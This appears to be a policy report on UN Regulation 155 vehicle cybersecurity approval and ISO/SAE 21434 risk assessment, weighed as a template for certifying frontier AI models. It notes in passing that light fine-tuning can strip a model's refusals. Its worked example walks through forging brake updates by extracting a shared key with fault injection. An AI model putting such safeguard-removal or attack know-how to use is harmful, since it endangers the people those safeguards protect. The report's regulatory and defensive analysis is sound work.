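# Vehicle cybersecurity type approval as a template for certifying frontier AI models

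## Vehicle type approval and frontier models: the background

Type approval is the procedure by which a public authority decides, before sale, that a vehicle's design meets the rules. The maker may then sell every unit built to that design. The European Union and Japan use type approval, but the United States does not. For most of its history, the procedure covered physical things such as brakes, lights and exhaust. Since 2022, under UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), the EU has also refused to approve a new type of car unless its maker can show that it controls the risk of hacking. R155 covers a product full of software that the maker keeps changing after sale and that strangers try to attack. Much the same is true of the most capable AI models, so R155 is a possible template for certifying them.

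### One car, from application to sale

Carmakers build too many cars of a single design for anyone to test each one. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, reasons in its guide *European Community Whole Vehicle Type Approval (ECWVTA)* that a few samples can represent the whole type.

At the start of January 2019, the Tesla Model 3 had reached drivers in the United States but not in Europe. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla is close to Model 3 approval for Europe sales* (2019), Tesla had approvals for individual systems of the car and lacked only approval of the whole vehicle. It was dealing with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, whose spokeswoman would not discuss the process.

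The Model 3 was approved under a 2007 EU directive. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) replaced that directive in September 2020 but kept the basic concept, according to *Type approval for vehicles*, a guide from the German car industry association VDA. A maker now applies to one approval authority, the national body that grants, extends, refuses or withdraws type approvals. The maker may choose the country, but after a refusal it may not take the same type to another one. Every application includes a declaration that no other authority has already refused the type.

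The application comes with an information folder of data, drawings and photographs, which defines the vehicle type. The authority can ask for more, including access to any software and algorithms it considers necessary.

The authority designates an organisation, called a technical service, to run tests or audits on its behalf. The technical service tests vehicles representative of the type. Where the rules give a range of test conditions, it may pick any value in the range, so the maker cannot prepare the car for one known setting. EU law also forbids makers to build in anything that changes a vehicle's performance during a test and so hides a breach of the rules in normal driving. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that did this, although an earlier EU law already banned such devices in emissions control.

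The authority then decides, looking at both the test results and the factory, because a good prototype is of little use if the production vehicles differ from it. It must refuse even a vehicle that meets every written requirement if it finds a serious risk to safety, health or the environment. RDW cleared the Model 3 for delivery across Europe, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Gets Green Light to Start Delivering Model 3 in Europe*. The news was public by 21 January, and Price (2019), in *Tesla's Model 3 Gets Approval for European Roads*, expected the long-range version to go on sale the next month.

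From then on, Tesla was responsible for vouching for each Model 3. The state examines a design once, and the manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for every car it builds, declaring that the car matches the approved type. An owner cannot register a car without this certificate.

After granting approval, the authority checks samples from production, at least once every three years where no other interval applies. The manufacturer must report any change to the information in the folder, and the authority decides whether that change needs new paperwork, new tests or a new approval. Since the 2018 reform, national authorities also spot-check a small number of cars already on the market. According to the VDA, Germany's authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, planned to inspect 70 vehicles a year and eventually 200.

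A later Tesla case gives some idea of how much work approval takes when the product is mostly software. In 2026 RDW approved FSD Supervised, a system that takes over many driving tasks while the driver stays responsible. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority worked on it for more than eighteen months and made over 1,000 test runs itself, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. It then required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, pending a vote by the member states, according to RDW's *explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*. EU law allows provisional approval of this kind for new technology that existing rules do not fit. RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, so few can get this much attention.

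### Why other countries accept the certificate

According to the European Commission's *Technical harmonisation*, a manufacturer that gets a vehicle type approved in one EU country can sell it in all of them without further tests. The 1958 Agreement, a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) treaty that had 54 parties in 2020, extends the idea beyond the EU.

Under the current text (United Nations, 2016), the parties adopt UN Regulations, and each country chooses which to apply. A country that applies a regulation must accept approvals that other parties have granted under it, "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". The approval is marked on the car by a small circle with the letter E and a number for the approving country. The sample mark in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) has E4, for the Netherlands.

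When a country finds a fault in a car approved abroad, it reports the fault to the authority that granted the approval, which must ensure that the maker fixes it. If the car still fails the technical requirements after three months, or six at most, that authority must withdraw the approval, temporarily or permanently. Other countries may ban sales of the car in the meantime. Even so, a country that accepts foreign approvals depends on the least careful authority among its partners.

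The United States is outside this arrangement. Its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes safety standards but does not approve vehicles. Under self-certification, which NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) describes, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the standards and is legally expected to use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA checks compliance afterwards through a testing program it has run since 1968. American carmakers therefore face binding rules, as European ones do, but need no official approval before the first sale. Several leading AI developers are American, so anyone who proposes type approval for their models is asking the United States to adopt a system it does not use for cars.

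The United States belongs to a separate 1998 treaty, along with China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, explains that this treaty produces non-binding templates, which each country may choose to turn into domestic rules.

### How cybersecurity became a condition of approval

In July 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, hacked a Jeep from miles away through its internet-connected entertainment system and cut its power while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Evidently, a car could pass every brake test and still be vulnerable to someone controlling its brakes remotely.

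Cars gave attackers many possible targets. By 2020 a car contained up to 150 electronic control units, which are small computers, and about 100 million lines of code, according to the UNECE announcement that Newsfile carried. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted R155 and a companion rule on software updates, UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), on 24 June 2020, Inside Global Tech reported. Both entered into force in January 2021.

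A UN Regulation binds carmakers only where a country or bloc applies it. The EU had already made protection against cyberattacks an approval requirement in *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), and it phased in R155. The rule has applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to all new vehicles since 7 July 2024, with later dates for small-series vehicles. The two-year gap gave carmakers time to deal with models they had designed before cybersecurity requirements existed.

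R155 requires two approvals, one of the manufacturer's processes for managing cyber risk and one of the vehicle type. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the approach as very different from that of conventional regulations. The agency audits management systems and interviews the people who run them. An authority can measure a braking distance but not security against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so it examines whether the manufacturer is competent to deal with them.

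The same forum went further in June 2026 and adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft that Inside Global Tech described a month earlier would have the maker present a safety case rather than pass a fixed set of tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The standard was a competent and careful human driver. This is probably the closest vehicle regulation has come to the problem that AI models pose, since nobody can list every situation that a self-driving car will meet.

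### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It is stored as a set of files containing very many numbers, called weights. A program combines these weights with the user's text to produce text, code or instructions to other software.

Developers obtain the weights by training. They start from random values and run huge quantities of text, code and images through the network. For text, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's prediction of the next fragment comes slightly closer to the real one. The trained model can translate, write programs and summarise a contract, although no engineer wrote rules for these tasks. The developer chooses the data, the structure of the network and the measure of success, but must run tests to discover what training has produced. Training sometimes produces unexpected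 behavior, a capability or tendency that the developer did not specify or foresee. Cars can also behave in ways their engineers did not expect, but a tester can check a car's brakes against a specification, whereas nobody has a complete specification for a frontier model.

After its initial training, a model is a poor assistant and may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of good answers, ratings of better and worse answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Many of the habits users notice, including refusing dangerous requests, come from this stage. Fine-tuning can continue after release, and people other than the developer can do it. A modest amount is sometimes enough to remove the refusals.

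Users nearly always use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. ChatGPT is an AI system, and OpenAI has changed the model inside it many times. One model can also be used in thousands of products. A model that can only return text to a student poses different risks from the same model with permission to run commands on a company's network. Under R155, cars belong to one vehicle type for approval if they share the maker's designation and the essentials of their electronic architecture and external interfaces, but there is no agreed equivalent of a vehicle type for AI.

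How people access the model matters just as much. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten a filter quickly or switch the model off. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model privately and alter it as they like, and researchers can inspect it without asking permission. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot make anyone delete the old one. A carmaker's control falls between these two cases. Customers have the cars, but the carmaker usually knows which ones it built and can often update or recall them.

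Developers also use new models internally before release, sometimes for months, to write code and run experiments, and may give them wide access to the company's computers. EU type approval applies to vehicles intended for public roads, so a prototype on a fenced test track does not need it. That is reasonable because a car on a fenced track can hurt few people. A model connected to a network is not contained in this way by default, and a certificate required only at release would not cover this internal use.

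### The question

Should the developer of a frontier model need a certificate of this kind before release, and if so, should it cover the model, the system around it or the firm? Few published sources discuss R155 and frontier models together, so most clause-by-clause parallels between them are inferences from the vehicle rules, not official proposals.

Whether vehicle cybersecurity type approval is a good template for frontier models depends mostly on four points. An approval covers a fixed design, so someone must decide which updates change a model enough to require a new assessment. Approval before release is also only as reliable as the tests behind it, and it is unclear how much unexpected behavior those tests can find. Someone must later correct the problems they miss, which is far easier with a hosted model than with weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Finally,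 R155, the UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, is a poor template if it has not made vehicles harder to hack, or if the authorities that apply it cannot tell a secure manufacturer from one with good paperwork.

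## How R155 approves a manufacturer and then a vehicle type

R155 requires two approvals. The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes by which it finds, treats and monitors cyber risk. It needs this certificate before it can apply for approval of a vehicle type. Its duties continue until the last vehicle of that type is off the road.

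The text now in force dates from January 2025 and applies to cars, buses, trucks, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. A clarification of its scope goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. UNECE also has an interpretation document that explains the aim of each paragraph of the regulation and the evidence that may satisfy it. Italy's transport ministry, the country's approval authority, built its audit procedure around that document in 2022. The procedure shows in some detail how one authority turns the text into checks.

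### The manufacturer's certificate

The manufacturer submits documents describing its CSMS and a signed declaration that the necessary processes "are installed and will be maintained". The approval authority or its technical service then assesses whether that is true. Under paragraph 7.2.2.2, the manufacturer must have processes for:

- managing cyber security within its organisation
- identifying risks to its vehicle types
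- assessing, categorising and treating those risks
- verifying that it manages them appropriately
- testing the security of a vehicle type
- keeping the risk assessment current
- monitoring for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, responding to them, and checking whether existing defences still work against new ones
- providing data for the analysis of attempted or successful attacks

These processes must cover three phases in the life of a vehicle type (7.2.2.1). Development lasts until approval, production lasts as long as the manufacturer builds the type, and post-production lasts from then until no vehicle of the type is still in operation.

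Suppliers write much of a car's software, but according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under R155. The manufacturer must therefore show how it manages its dependence on suppliers and service providers (7.2.2.5), usually through contracts. UNECE concedes in its interpretation document that binding requirements are hard to pass down beyond the supplier's own suppliers. GlobalAutoRegs reported that the UK proposed separate approvals for components in April 2026, and a working group is now studying the idea.

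An auditor cannot tell from a procedure manual whether anyone follows it, so the interpretation document describes signs of failure. A manufacturer should fail on its general processes if staff routinely bypass them to meet business goals. It should fail on risk identification if it identifies risks once and never again. It should fail on testing if it assumes that its cars are secure because nobody has reported a problem. The audit covers only processes that matter to vehicle security, so a carmaker's payroll system would normally be outside it.

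In Italy, two or three officials visit the manufacturer for up to five days. The Italian ministry audits on site partly because some documents are too confidential to send, and partly to see whether the organisation really uses its processes. The officials score each requirement 2, 1 or 0. The manufacturer passes with an average of at least 1.7 and no zeros. With an average between 1.4 and 1.7 and no zeros, it must make corrections and undergo another audit. Any other result is a failure. These pass marks are Italy's own, since R155 contains no such scale. The maximum times for all the steps add up to 21 days, not counting a repeat audit.

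The certificate is a short form with the manufacturer's name, the number of the audit report and an expiry date, but no grade. It is valid for at most three years (6.7), after which the authority must assess the CSMS again before extending the certificate or issuing a new one. The authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not (6.8). Italy carries out such checks at least once a year. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the relevance of the certificate (6.9).

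Under paragraph 6.11, the expiry or withdrawal of a manufacturer's certificate counts as a modification of every vehicle approval to which the CSMS was relevant. The authority then reconsiders those approvals rather than cancelling them automatically, and may withdraw them if the vehicles no longer meet the conditions. One failed audit could therefore affect every model a company sells, which makes this a serious threat but may also make an authority hesitate to carry it out.

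### The approval of the vehicle type

A manufacturer with a valid certificate can apply for approval of a vehicle type. The application must describe the vehicle's relevant systems, how they interact and how they connect to the outside world. It must also document the results of the risk assessment, the mitigations, the tests and the treatment of suppliers. The manufacturer may keep supporting material on its own premises but must make it available for inspection (3.3). Even when information is a trade secret, the manufacturer must provide enough of it for the checks, and the authority must keep it confidential (3.2.2).

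Paragraph 7.3.3 sets the central requirement of the application. The manufacturer must identify the critical elements of the vehicle type and perform an "exhaustive risk assessment". The assessment must cover each element, how the elements interact, and external systems such as the servers that the car contacts. It must also consider every threat in Annex 5 of the regulation and any other relevant risk. Manufacturers usually use the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) method in ISO/SAE 21434, which rates each threat by its impact and by how feasible the attack is.

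An authority cannot fully verify that a risk assessment is "exhaustive." It can check that the manufacturer considered every threat on R155's list, but it can only judge how hard the manufacturer looked for others. According to UNECE's interpretation document, the manufacturer may also conclude that a listed threat is irrelevant or negligible for its vehicle, as long as it gives reasons.

The manufacturer must then protect the vehicle against the risks it has identified, using "proportionate" mitigations (7.3.4). It must use any mitigation listed in Annex 5 that is relevant to a risk, and find another if the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. The interpretation document also lets the manufacturer argue that a different mitigation suits the risk, so that the list does not block new defensive technology. Other paragraphs set more specific duties, such as securing any part of the vehicle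 set aside for third-party apps and equipping the vehicle to detect attacks and keep data for investigating them.

Before applying, the manufacturer must do "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures (7.3.6). R155 has no list of required tests, as INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes in *New cybersecurity regulations for vehicles in 2024* (2024).

The authority or its technical service checks the documents, then tests a vehicle of the type to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it described (5.1.2). It may run the tests with the manufacturer. It tests only a sample of the measures, focusing on risks rated high in the risk assessment, though it may look at others.

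The manufacturer writes the risk assessment, so if it underrates a risk, an official tester is less likely to look there. The tester also only has to confirm that the documented defences exist, which is a much smaller job than searching the car for unknown vulnerabilities. In Italy, the technical service picks some of the tests that the manufacturer or a laboratory has already run and has them repeated under its supervision. It has two days for this, out of a maximum of 17 for the whole approval.

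### One threat followed through Annex 5

Annex 5 is the closest thing in R155 to a technical checklist. Part A lists threats numbered up to 32, most with separately numbered examples. Part B links the threats to mitigations in the vehicle, and Part C links them to mitigations elsewhere, such as on the manufacturer's servers. The mitigations are numbered up to M24.

Suppose a car receives software updates over the mobile network. Threat 12 is the misuse or compromise of update procedures, and example 12.1 includes fabricating an over-the-air update. If the car accepted a fabricated update, an attacker could replace software that the driver relies on. The manufacturer has to consider example 12.1 in its risk assessment and would probably rate the impact as severe.

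In Part B, 12.1 leads to mitigation M16, which reads in full, "Secure software update procedures shall be employed". INCIBE suggests some ways to follow it, including having the car check that an update is genuine and unaltered before installing it. Carmakers can do this by digitally signing each update with a secret key and having the car reject any update without a valid signature.

This defence fails if someone steals the key, because the car will then accept a malicious update as genuine. Annex 5 lists key theft as a separate threat, 12.4, and links it to mitigation M11, which requires security controls for storing cryptographic keys. INCIBE suggests measures such as using dedicated secure hardware and keeping keys offline. Another threat, 1.1, is a dishonest employee with access to the update server. Part C addresses this with M1, controls against insider attacks.

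In its application, the manufacturer records the risks, the defences against them and the tests it has done. A technical service could then try to install an altered update on a sample car and see whether the car rejects it. An assessor can thus trace a threat from the list to a design decision and then to a test result.

The value of this depends heavily on the assessor, since M16 does little more than restate the problem. INCIBE describes the mitigations as "quite general and open to interpretation". Two are also weaker than the rest, because the manufacturer only "should" consider measures to protect against viruses (M14) and to detect malicious messages inside the car's own network (M15). But general wording has an advantage, because a list of particular technologies would go out of date.

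Annex 5 consists almost entirely of ways attackers can get in or data can leak or be lost. This suggests that an equivalent for frontier models would need another kind of entry, since a model may behave unexpectedly without any attacker being involved.

### When the authority must refuse

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not met one or more of the requirements for vehicle types in paragraph 7.3. Paragraph 5.1.3 names four failures in particular:

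- The manufacturer did not perform the exhaustive risk assessment, or left out risks related to the threats in Annex 5.
- It did not protect the vehicle against risks that it had itself identified, or did not implement proportionate mitigations.
- It did not secure the part of the vehicle that stores or runs aftermarket software.
- It did not do enough testing before approval to show that its measures work.

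The authority must also refuse approval if it has not received enough information to assess the vehicle's security (5.1.4). The manufacturer therefore has to supply the evidence, and the authority does not have to hack the car or prove that it is dangerous before refusing.

R155 currently lets an authority approve a vehicle based on a CSMS certificate issued by another country's authority. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed making the use of another authority's certificate a further ground for refusing approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The same authority would then assess both the manufacturer and the vehicle. A UK paper had pointed out a month earlier that this would have large consequences for carmakers that use several authorities. The proposals were still under review in September.

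### Relief for older designs

Regulators phased R155 in, and they also relaxed some of its requirements for car, truck, bus and trailer types first approved before 1 July 2024. A manufacturer that could show it had been unable to develop the type under its CSMS needed only to demonstrate that it had "adequately considered" cyber security during development (7.3.1). If a mitigation in Annex 5 was not technically feasible, the manufacturer could use another appropriate one, but had to give the authority its assessment of feasibility (7.3.4).

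The relief covers only the development phase. Production and post-production must comply fully with the certified CSMS, according to UNECE's interpretation document. The relief has no end date, because it applies to every later extension of the same approval. When the manufacturer modifies a type that has this relief after July 2024, it should follow its CSMS "as much as possible" and must justify any departure. Two new cars with the same R155 mark may therefore have met different standards during development.

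For motorcycles and similar vehicles, the equivalent cut-off is 1 July 2029. The EU will make R155 compulsory for new types of these vehicles from December 2027 and for existing types from June 2029, according to *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (Medam, 2026), a study of how R155 fits with other EU cybersecurity law.

### After approval

A car can become less secure without changing when somebody discovers a new way to attack it, so R155 requires the manufacturer to monitor continually (7.2.2.4). Its monitoring must include cars already registered, and it must be able to detect threats and attacks from vehicle data and logs. It must also respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, particularly on consent.

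R155 does not specify what data the manufacturer must collect, or how much. INCIBE considers real-time monitoring of cars very likely impractical, because they lose their connection, last a long time and change hands. It recommends that each car record relevant events itself and send them when it reconnects.

At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including relevant information on new attacks (7.4.1). It must also confirm that the mitigations in its vehicle types are still effective and describe any further action it has taken. The authority or technical service must verify this information and can require the manufacturer to fix defences that no longer work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate (7.4.2).

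The manufacturer must separately notify the authority of every modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents behind the approval (8.1). The authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the vehicle, or it can carry out a further assessment, with new tests where relevant. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. In practice, the manufacturer first judges whether a change affects cybersecurity, so the authority may never hear of an update that looks harmless to the manufacturer's engineers.

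The authority may withdraw the type approval itself if the manufacturer does not comply with R155 or if sample vehicles fail (10.1). If it does, it must immediately inform the other countries that apply the regulation. This withdrawal is optional, whereas the authority must withdraw the certificate of a CSMS that no longer meets the requirements. R155 contains no procedure for recalling cars that customers already own.

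### What the text leaves open

R155 sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. A regulator could in principle require that the chance of a successful remote attack stay below some figure, but there is no good way to measure that chance. According to UNECE's interpretation document, the risk that remains after mitigation should be within the manufacturer's own stated tolerance. The manufacturer proposes this standard, and the authority can question the reasoning behind it.

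China's expert told a UNECE working party in May 2022 that R155's lack of pass/fail criteria was a problem for a national standard based on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for recommendations on uniform provisions concerning cyber security and software updates* (2022). Italy's scoring system sets a pass mark, but the score measures how well a manufacturer meets each requirement, not how likely its cars are to be hacked. Letting a developer choose its own risk tolerance would be harder to defend for a frontier model if the model's failure could harm many people who never agreed to use it.

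R155 also sets no fixed deadline for repairs. The manufacturer must mitigate threats and vulnerabilities that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe" (7.2.2.3). Under the interpretation document, the manufacturer sets its own time limits according to the seriousness of the problem, justifies them, and monitors whether it keeps to them. Some flexibility is sensible, because flaws in a map display and in the steering should not have the same deadline, and a rushed update to a moving vehicle's software can itself be dangerous. However, an owner cannot find out from R155 how long a known vulnerability may remain in the car.

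Other EU laws set specific reporting deadlines. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers many other digital products but not type-approved vehicles, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Medam notes that medium and large carmakers have a similar timetable for incidents under a separate EU directive on the security of organisations. These deadlines apply to telling the authorities, not to fixing the product. R155 sets no deadline for either, and the only fixed interval in its reporting rules is the year between reports.

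The oddest gap in R155 is that it sets no minimum number of years for which a manufacturer must supply security updates, even though the post-production phase lasts until no vehicle of the type is in use. A car designed in 2026 and still driven in 2060 would remain within the company's CSMS. The interpretation document allows a CSMS to include procedures for ending support, and possibly for disconnecting functions that the car does not legally need. A manufacturer might therefore argue that it has dealt with an old car's risks by taking it offline. The German industry association, the VDA, regards the post-production duty as indefinite and impossible to meet in practice. Its *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025) asks for a defined end of support in the regulation. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany's government asked what legal basis such duties have once production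 has ended, and what happens to the cars if the manufacturer no longer exists.

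## How ISO/SAE 21434 assesses and tracks risk

ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an engineers' association, published it in August 2021. Most carmakers use it to meet R155's requirements on risk assessment and monitoring.

R155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only as an example of the risk assessment knowledge an authority's staff should have. UNECE's interpretation document links the two more closely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle forum updated that document in June 2022 to match the standard's final text. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, take the document to mean that following the standard is a good way to achieve at least partial compliance with R155. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency considers that the regulation's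 requirements "can be closely mapped" to the standard. A carmaker may use another method, but must then convince the authority that it is as thorough.

### The clauses, from company policy to scrapping

The first four of the fifteen clauses cover scope, references and vocabulary. Clause 5 applies to the company as a whole. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020), a guide to an earlier draft, says managers must set rules for cybersecurity, assign responsibilities, foster a culture that supports security and arrange audits. Under clause 6, each development project plans its security work and produces a cybersecurity case, an argument that the product is secure enough. Clause 7 governs work that a carmaker shares with suppliers. The two sides agree in a contract who does what and how they will exchange information about vulnerabilities.

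Clauses 9 to 14 cover the stages of a product's life. In the concept phase (clause 9), engineers define an item (a system or group of systems that performs a function in the vehicle) and set cybersecurity goals for it. During development (clause 10), they turn the goals into detailed requirements and a design, and look for vulnerabilities in that design. Validation (clause 11) takes place on the vehicle and must confirm that the item achieves its goals and that the remaining risk is acceptable. During production (clause 12), the manufacturer must avoid introducing new vulnerabilities. Clause 13 covers incident response and updates, and clause 14 covers the end of support and decommissioning.

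Clause 15 contains the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) method. Engineers can use it at any stage, from an early sketch to the discovery of a flaw years after sale.

### Monitoring and managing vulnerabilities

Clause 8 covers four continual activities that run alongside all these phases. A carmaker would normally use them to meet R155's requirement to keep monitoring its cars after sale.

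Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in software that many companies use to open compressed files. As part of its monitoring (8.3), the carmaker collects such reports from researchers, governments, suppliers and customers, along with logs from its own vehicles. Staff set triggers in advance, such as the names of suppliers and software packages, and anything that matches one moves to the next step.

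In event evaluation (8.4), the carmaker establishes whether a software flaw creates a weakness in one of its products, for example because the braking controller contains the affected version. The carmaker then does a vulnerability analysis (8.5), looking for an attack path, which is a sequence of steps someone could use to exploit the weakness. If the controller never opens files from outside, there may be no such path, in which case the weakness does not count as a vulnerability. In vulnerability management (8.6), the carmaker assesses and treats the risk of each vulnerability, or simply applies a fix if one is available.

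Triggers only work for products that the carmaker knows about. The MiCODUS MV720 is a GPS tracker that can cut off a car's fuel supply remotely. In July 2022 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published five vulnerabilities in it, including a master password built into the product. Medam traced how a carmaker would process such a warning. If a customer had fitted a tracker that the carmaker had no record of, the carmaker would have no trigger for it, and the warning would go no further. No rule that Medam reviewed obliges the maker of such a device to tell the carmaker, and the only route the standard defines for exchanging this information is a contract between them.

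Grimm and colleagues found other weaknesses by comparing clause 8 with established guidance for computer security teams, because in 2023 carmakers had little experience of handling incidents. Under the standard, staff sort reports into relevant and irrelevant but do not have to rank them by urgency. They can also start incident response only from within vulnerability management. That order makes little sense when a carmaker notices an attack on its cars before it knows which flaw the attackers are using, because it should contain the attack before looking for the cause.

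### One TARA in full: a forged update to the brakes

This example uses an invented car and the standard's sample scoring scales, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces.

The item is a braking controller that receives software updates over the mobile network. Another unit in the car handles the connection and passes on whatever it receives without checking it. The asset is the controller's software, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that nobody has altered it without permission.

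Engineers next write a damage scenario, which describes the harm. In this scenario, the driver brakes at motorway speed, but the car does not slow down and hits the vehicle in front. The threat scenario describes the cause, which is that an attacker sends a forged update and the controller installs it.

They rate the impact of the damage scenario in four categories, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. People could die in this crash, so the safety impact is severe. A reasonable team might rate the operational impact major, the financial impact moderate and the privacy impact negligible. The example uses the highest of these four ratings. In a worked example from the draft that Dantas and colleagues describe, a car's headlamps go out at night and the safety impact is rated major. Impact ratings cover harm to road users, so the cost of a recall to the carmaker does not count unless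 the company adds a category for it.

Feasibility depends on the attack path. In the first design, the controller accepts any update in the right format, so an attacker only has to study the format, imitate the carmaker's server and send altered software. The team scores five factors for the whole path and adds them up. A lower total means an easier attack. Totals up to 13 are rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

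| Factor | No check on updates | Shared key, attack not yet published | Shared key, attack tool published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a month: 4 | up to six months: 17 | up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | restricted: 3 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 |
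| Total | 10 | 27 | 11 |
| Feasibility | high | very low | high |
| Risk value (severe impact) | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The scores for the unprotected design are illustrative. The other two sets are reference values that Breier and Hou derived from published attacks on checks of this kind.

A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Severe impact and high feasibility give 5. The carmaker can avoid the risk (for instance, by dropping the feature), reduce it, share it or retain it. Here it decides to reduce the risk, so it sets a cybersecurity goal: the braking controller shall run only software that the carmaker has authorised.

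To meet the goal, the engineers choose a cheap method. The carmaker uses a secret key to calculate a code for each update, and the controller uses the same key to check the code. Every car of this model contains the same key.

The team then has to assess the new design, which has a different attack path. An attacker buys a used controller and fires electromagnetic pulses at its processor just as it checks whether its software is genuine. If the timing is right, the processor skips the check and runs the attacker's program, which copies the key. The attacker can then forge updates for every car of that model. In 2023, researchers used a similar attack to extract software and secrets from controllers made by two manufacturers.

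Finding the right position and timing for the pulse takes an expert several months. That brings the total to 27 if forging and sending the update adds nothing to the scores. Feasibility is then very low, and the risk value falls to 2. Breier and Hou regard 3 as a common threshold for reducing a risk, so the carmaker would probably retain this one. It would have to record its reason as a cybersecurity claim, for example that nobody has a practical attack on this type of processor.

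### The same car after someone publishes a tool

Two years later, a researcher publishes instructions and a program for attacking this family of processors. Equipment that can produce the pulses needed for the attack starts at a few hundred dollars. The carmaker's triggers include the name of the processor family, so the team receives the researcher's publication and rates the attack path again.

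An attacker who follows the instructions needs about a week instead of several months. The time score drops from 17 to 1, which lowers the total from 27 to 11 and raises feasibility from very low to high. Although nothing in the car has changed, the risk value returns to 5 and the claim that justified retaining the risk is now false.

Replacing the key would not help for long, because the attacker could copy the new one in the same way. A better treatment is to switch to digital signatures. The car then contains only a public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. Someone could still tamper with a controller on a workbench, but would learn nothing that helps to forge updates for other cars. This switch changes only the requirements under the cybersecurity goal, not the goal itself. Attackers may already be able to forge messages on the update channel, so the carmaker might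 have to call the cars into workshops to install the fix.

The window of opportunity scores 0 throughout because the key is shared. The attacker can work on a purchased controller for as long as necessary without touching a victim's car. If the attacker had to remove the controller from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed, this factor would score 10, the total would be 21, and feasibility would be low.

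The team should also check for easier routes to the same key. If the factory had left a debugging port open, an attacker could read the key with ordinary tools, and that attack would score a total of about 4. A threat scenario normally takes the rating of its easiest path, so improving the processor's resistance to pulses would not change the rating until the carmaker closed the port.

### Which numbers are optional

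The factor scores in the table are examples from an informative annex, and a company may replace them. The thresholds and the risk matrix are informative too. The standard itself requires the four impact categories, the four levels of impact and of feasibility, and a risk value from 1 to 5. Two carmakers could therefore give the same flaw different risk values and both comply.

The choice of method can matter more than the choice of numbers. The same annex has two simpler ways to rate feasibility. One looks only at how close the attacker must be, so an attack over a network is high and an attack that needs physical access is very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software flaws:

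E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's position, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user must act. For physical access, V is 0.20, and the product of the other three is at most 0.556. E therefore cannot exceed 0.91, which is within the very low range of up to 1.05.

If the carmaker had used either of these methods, the published tool would not have changed the attack's rating of very low or its risk value of 2, because the attack requires physical access to a controller. Breier and Hou examined ten successful published attacks on automotive components and found that both methods would rate all ten as very low. This shows that a carmaker can monitor diligently and still miss a real increase in risk because its formula does not account for the new information. Breier and Hou chose the ten attacks deliberately, so the result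 does not show how often the methods fail.

### What researchers find weak

#### Repeatability

Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) write in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* that a good method should lead different experts to the same list of threats. The example scale makes it hard for experts to agree on ratings. An attack that takes up to a month scores 4 for time, and one that takes slightly longer scores 17. In the braking example, an analyst who expected the first attack to take four weeks would get a total of 14, or medium feasibility, while a colleague who expected five weeks would get 27, or very low feasibility.

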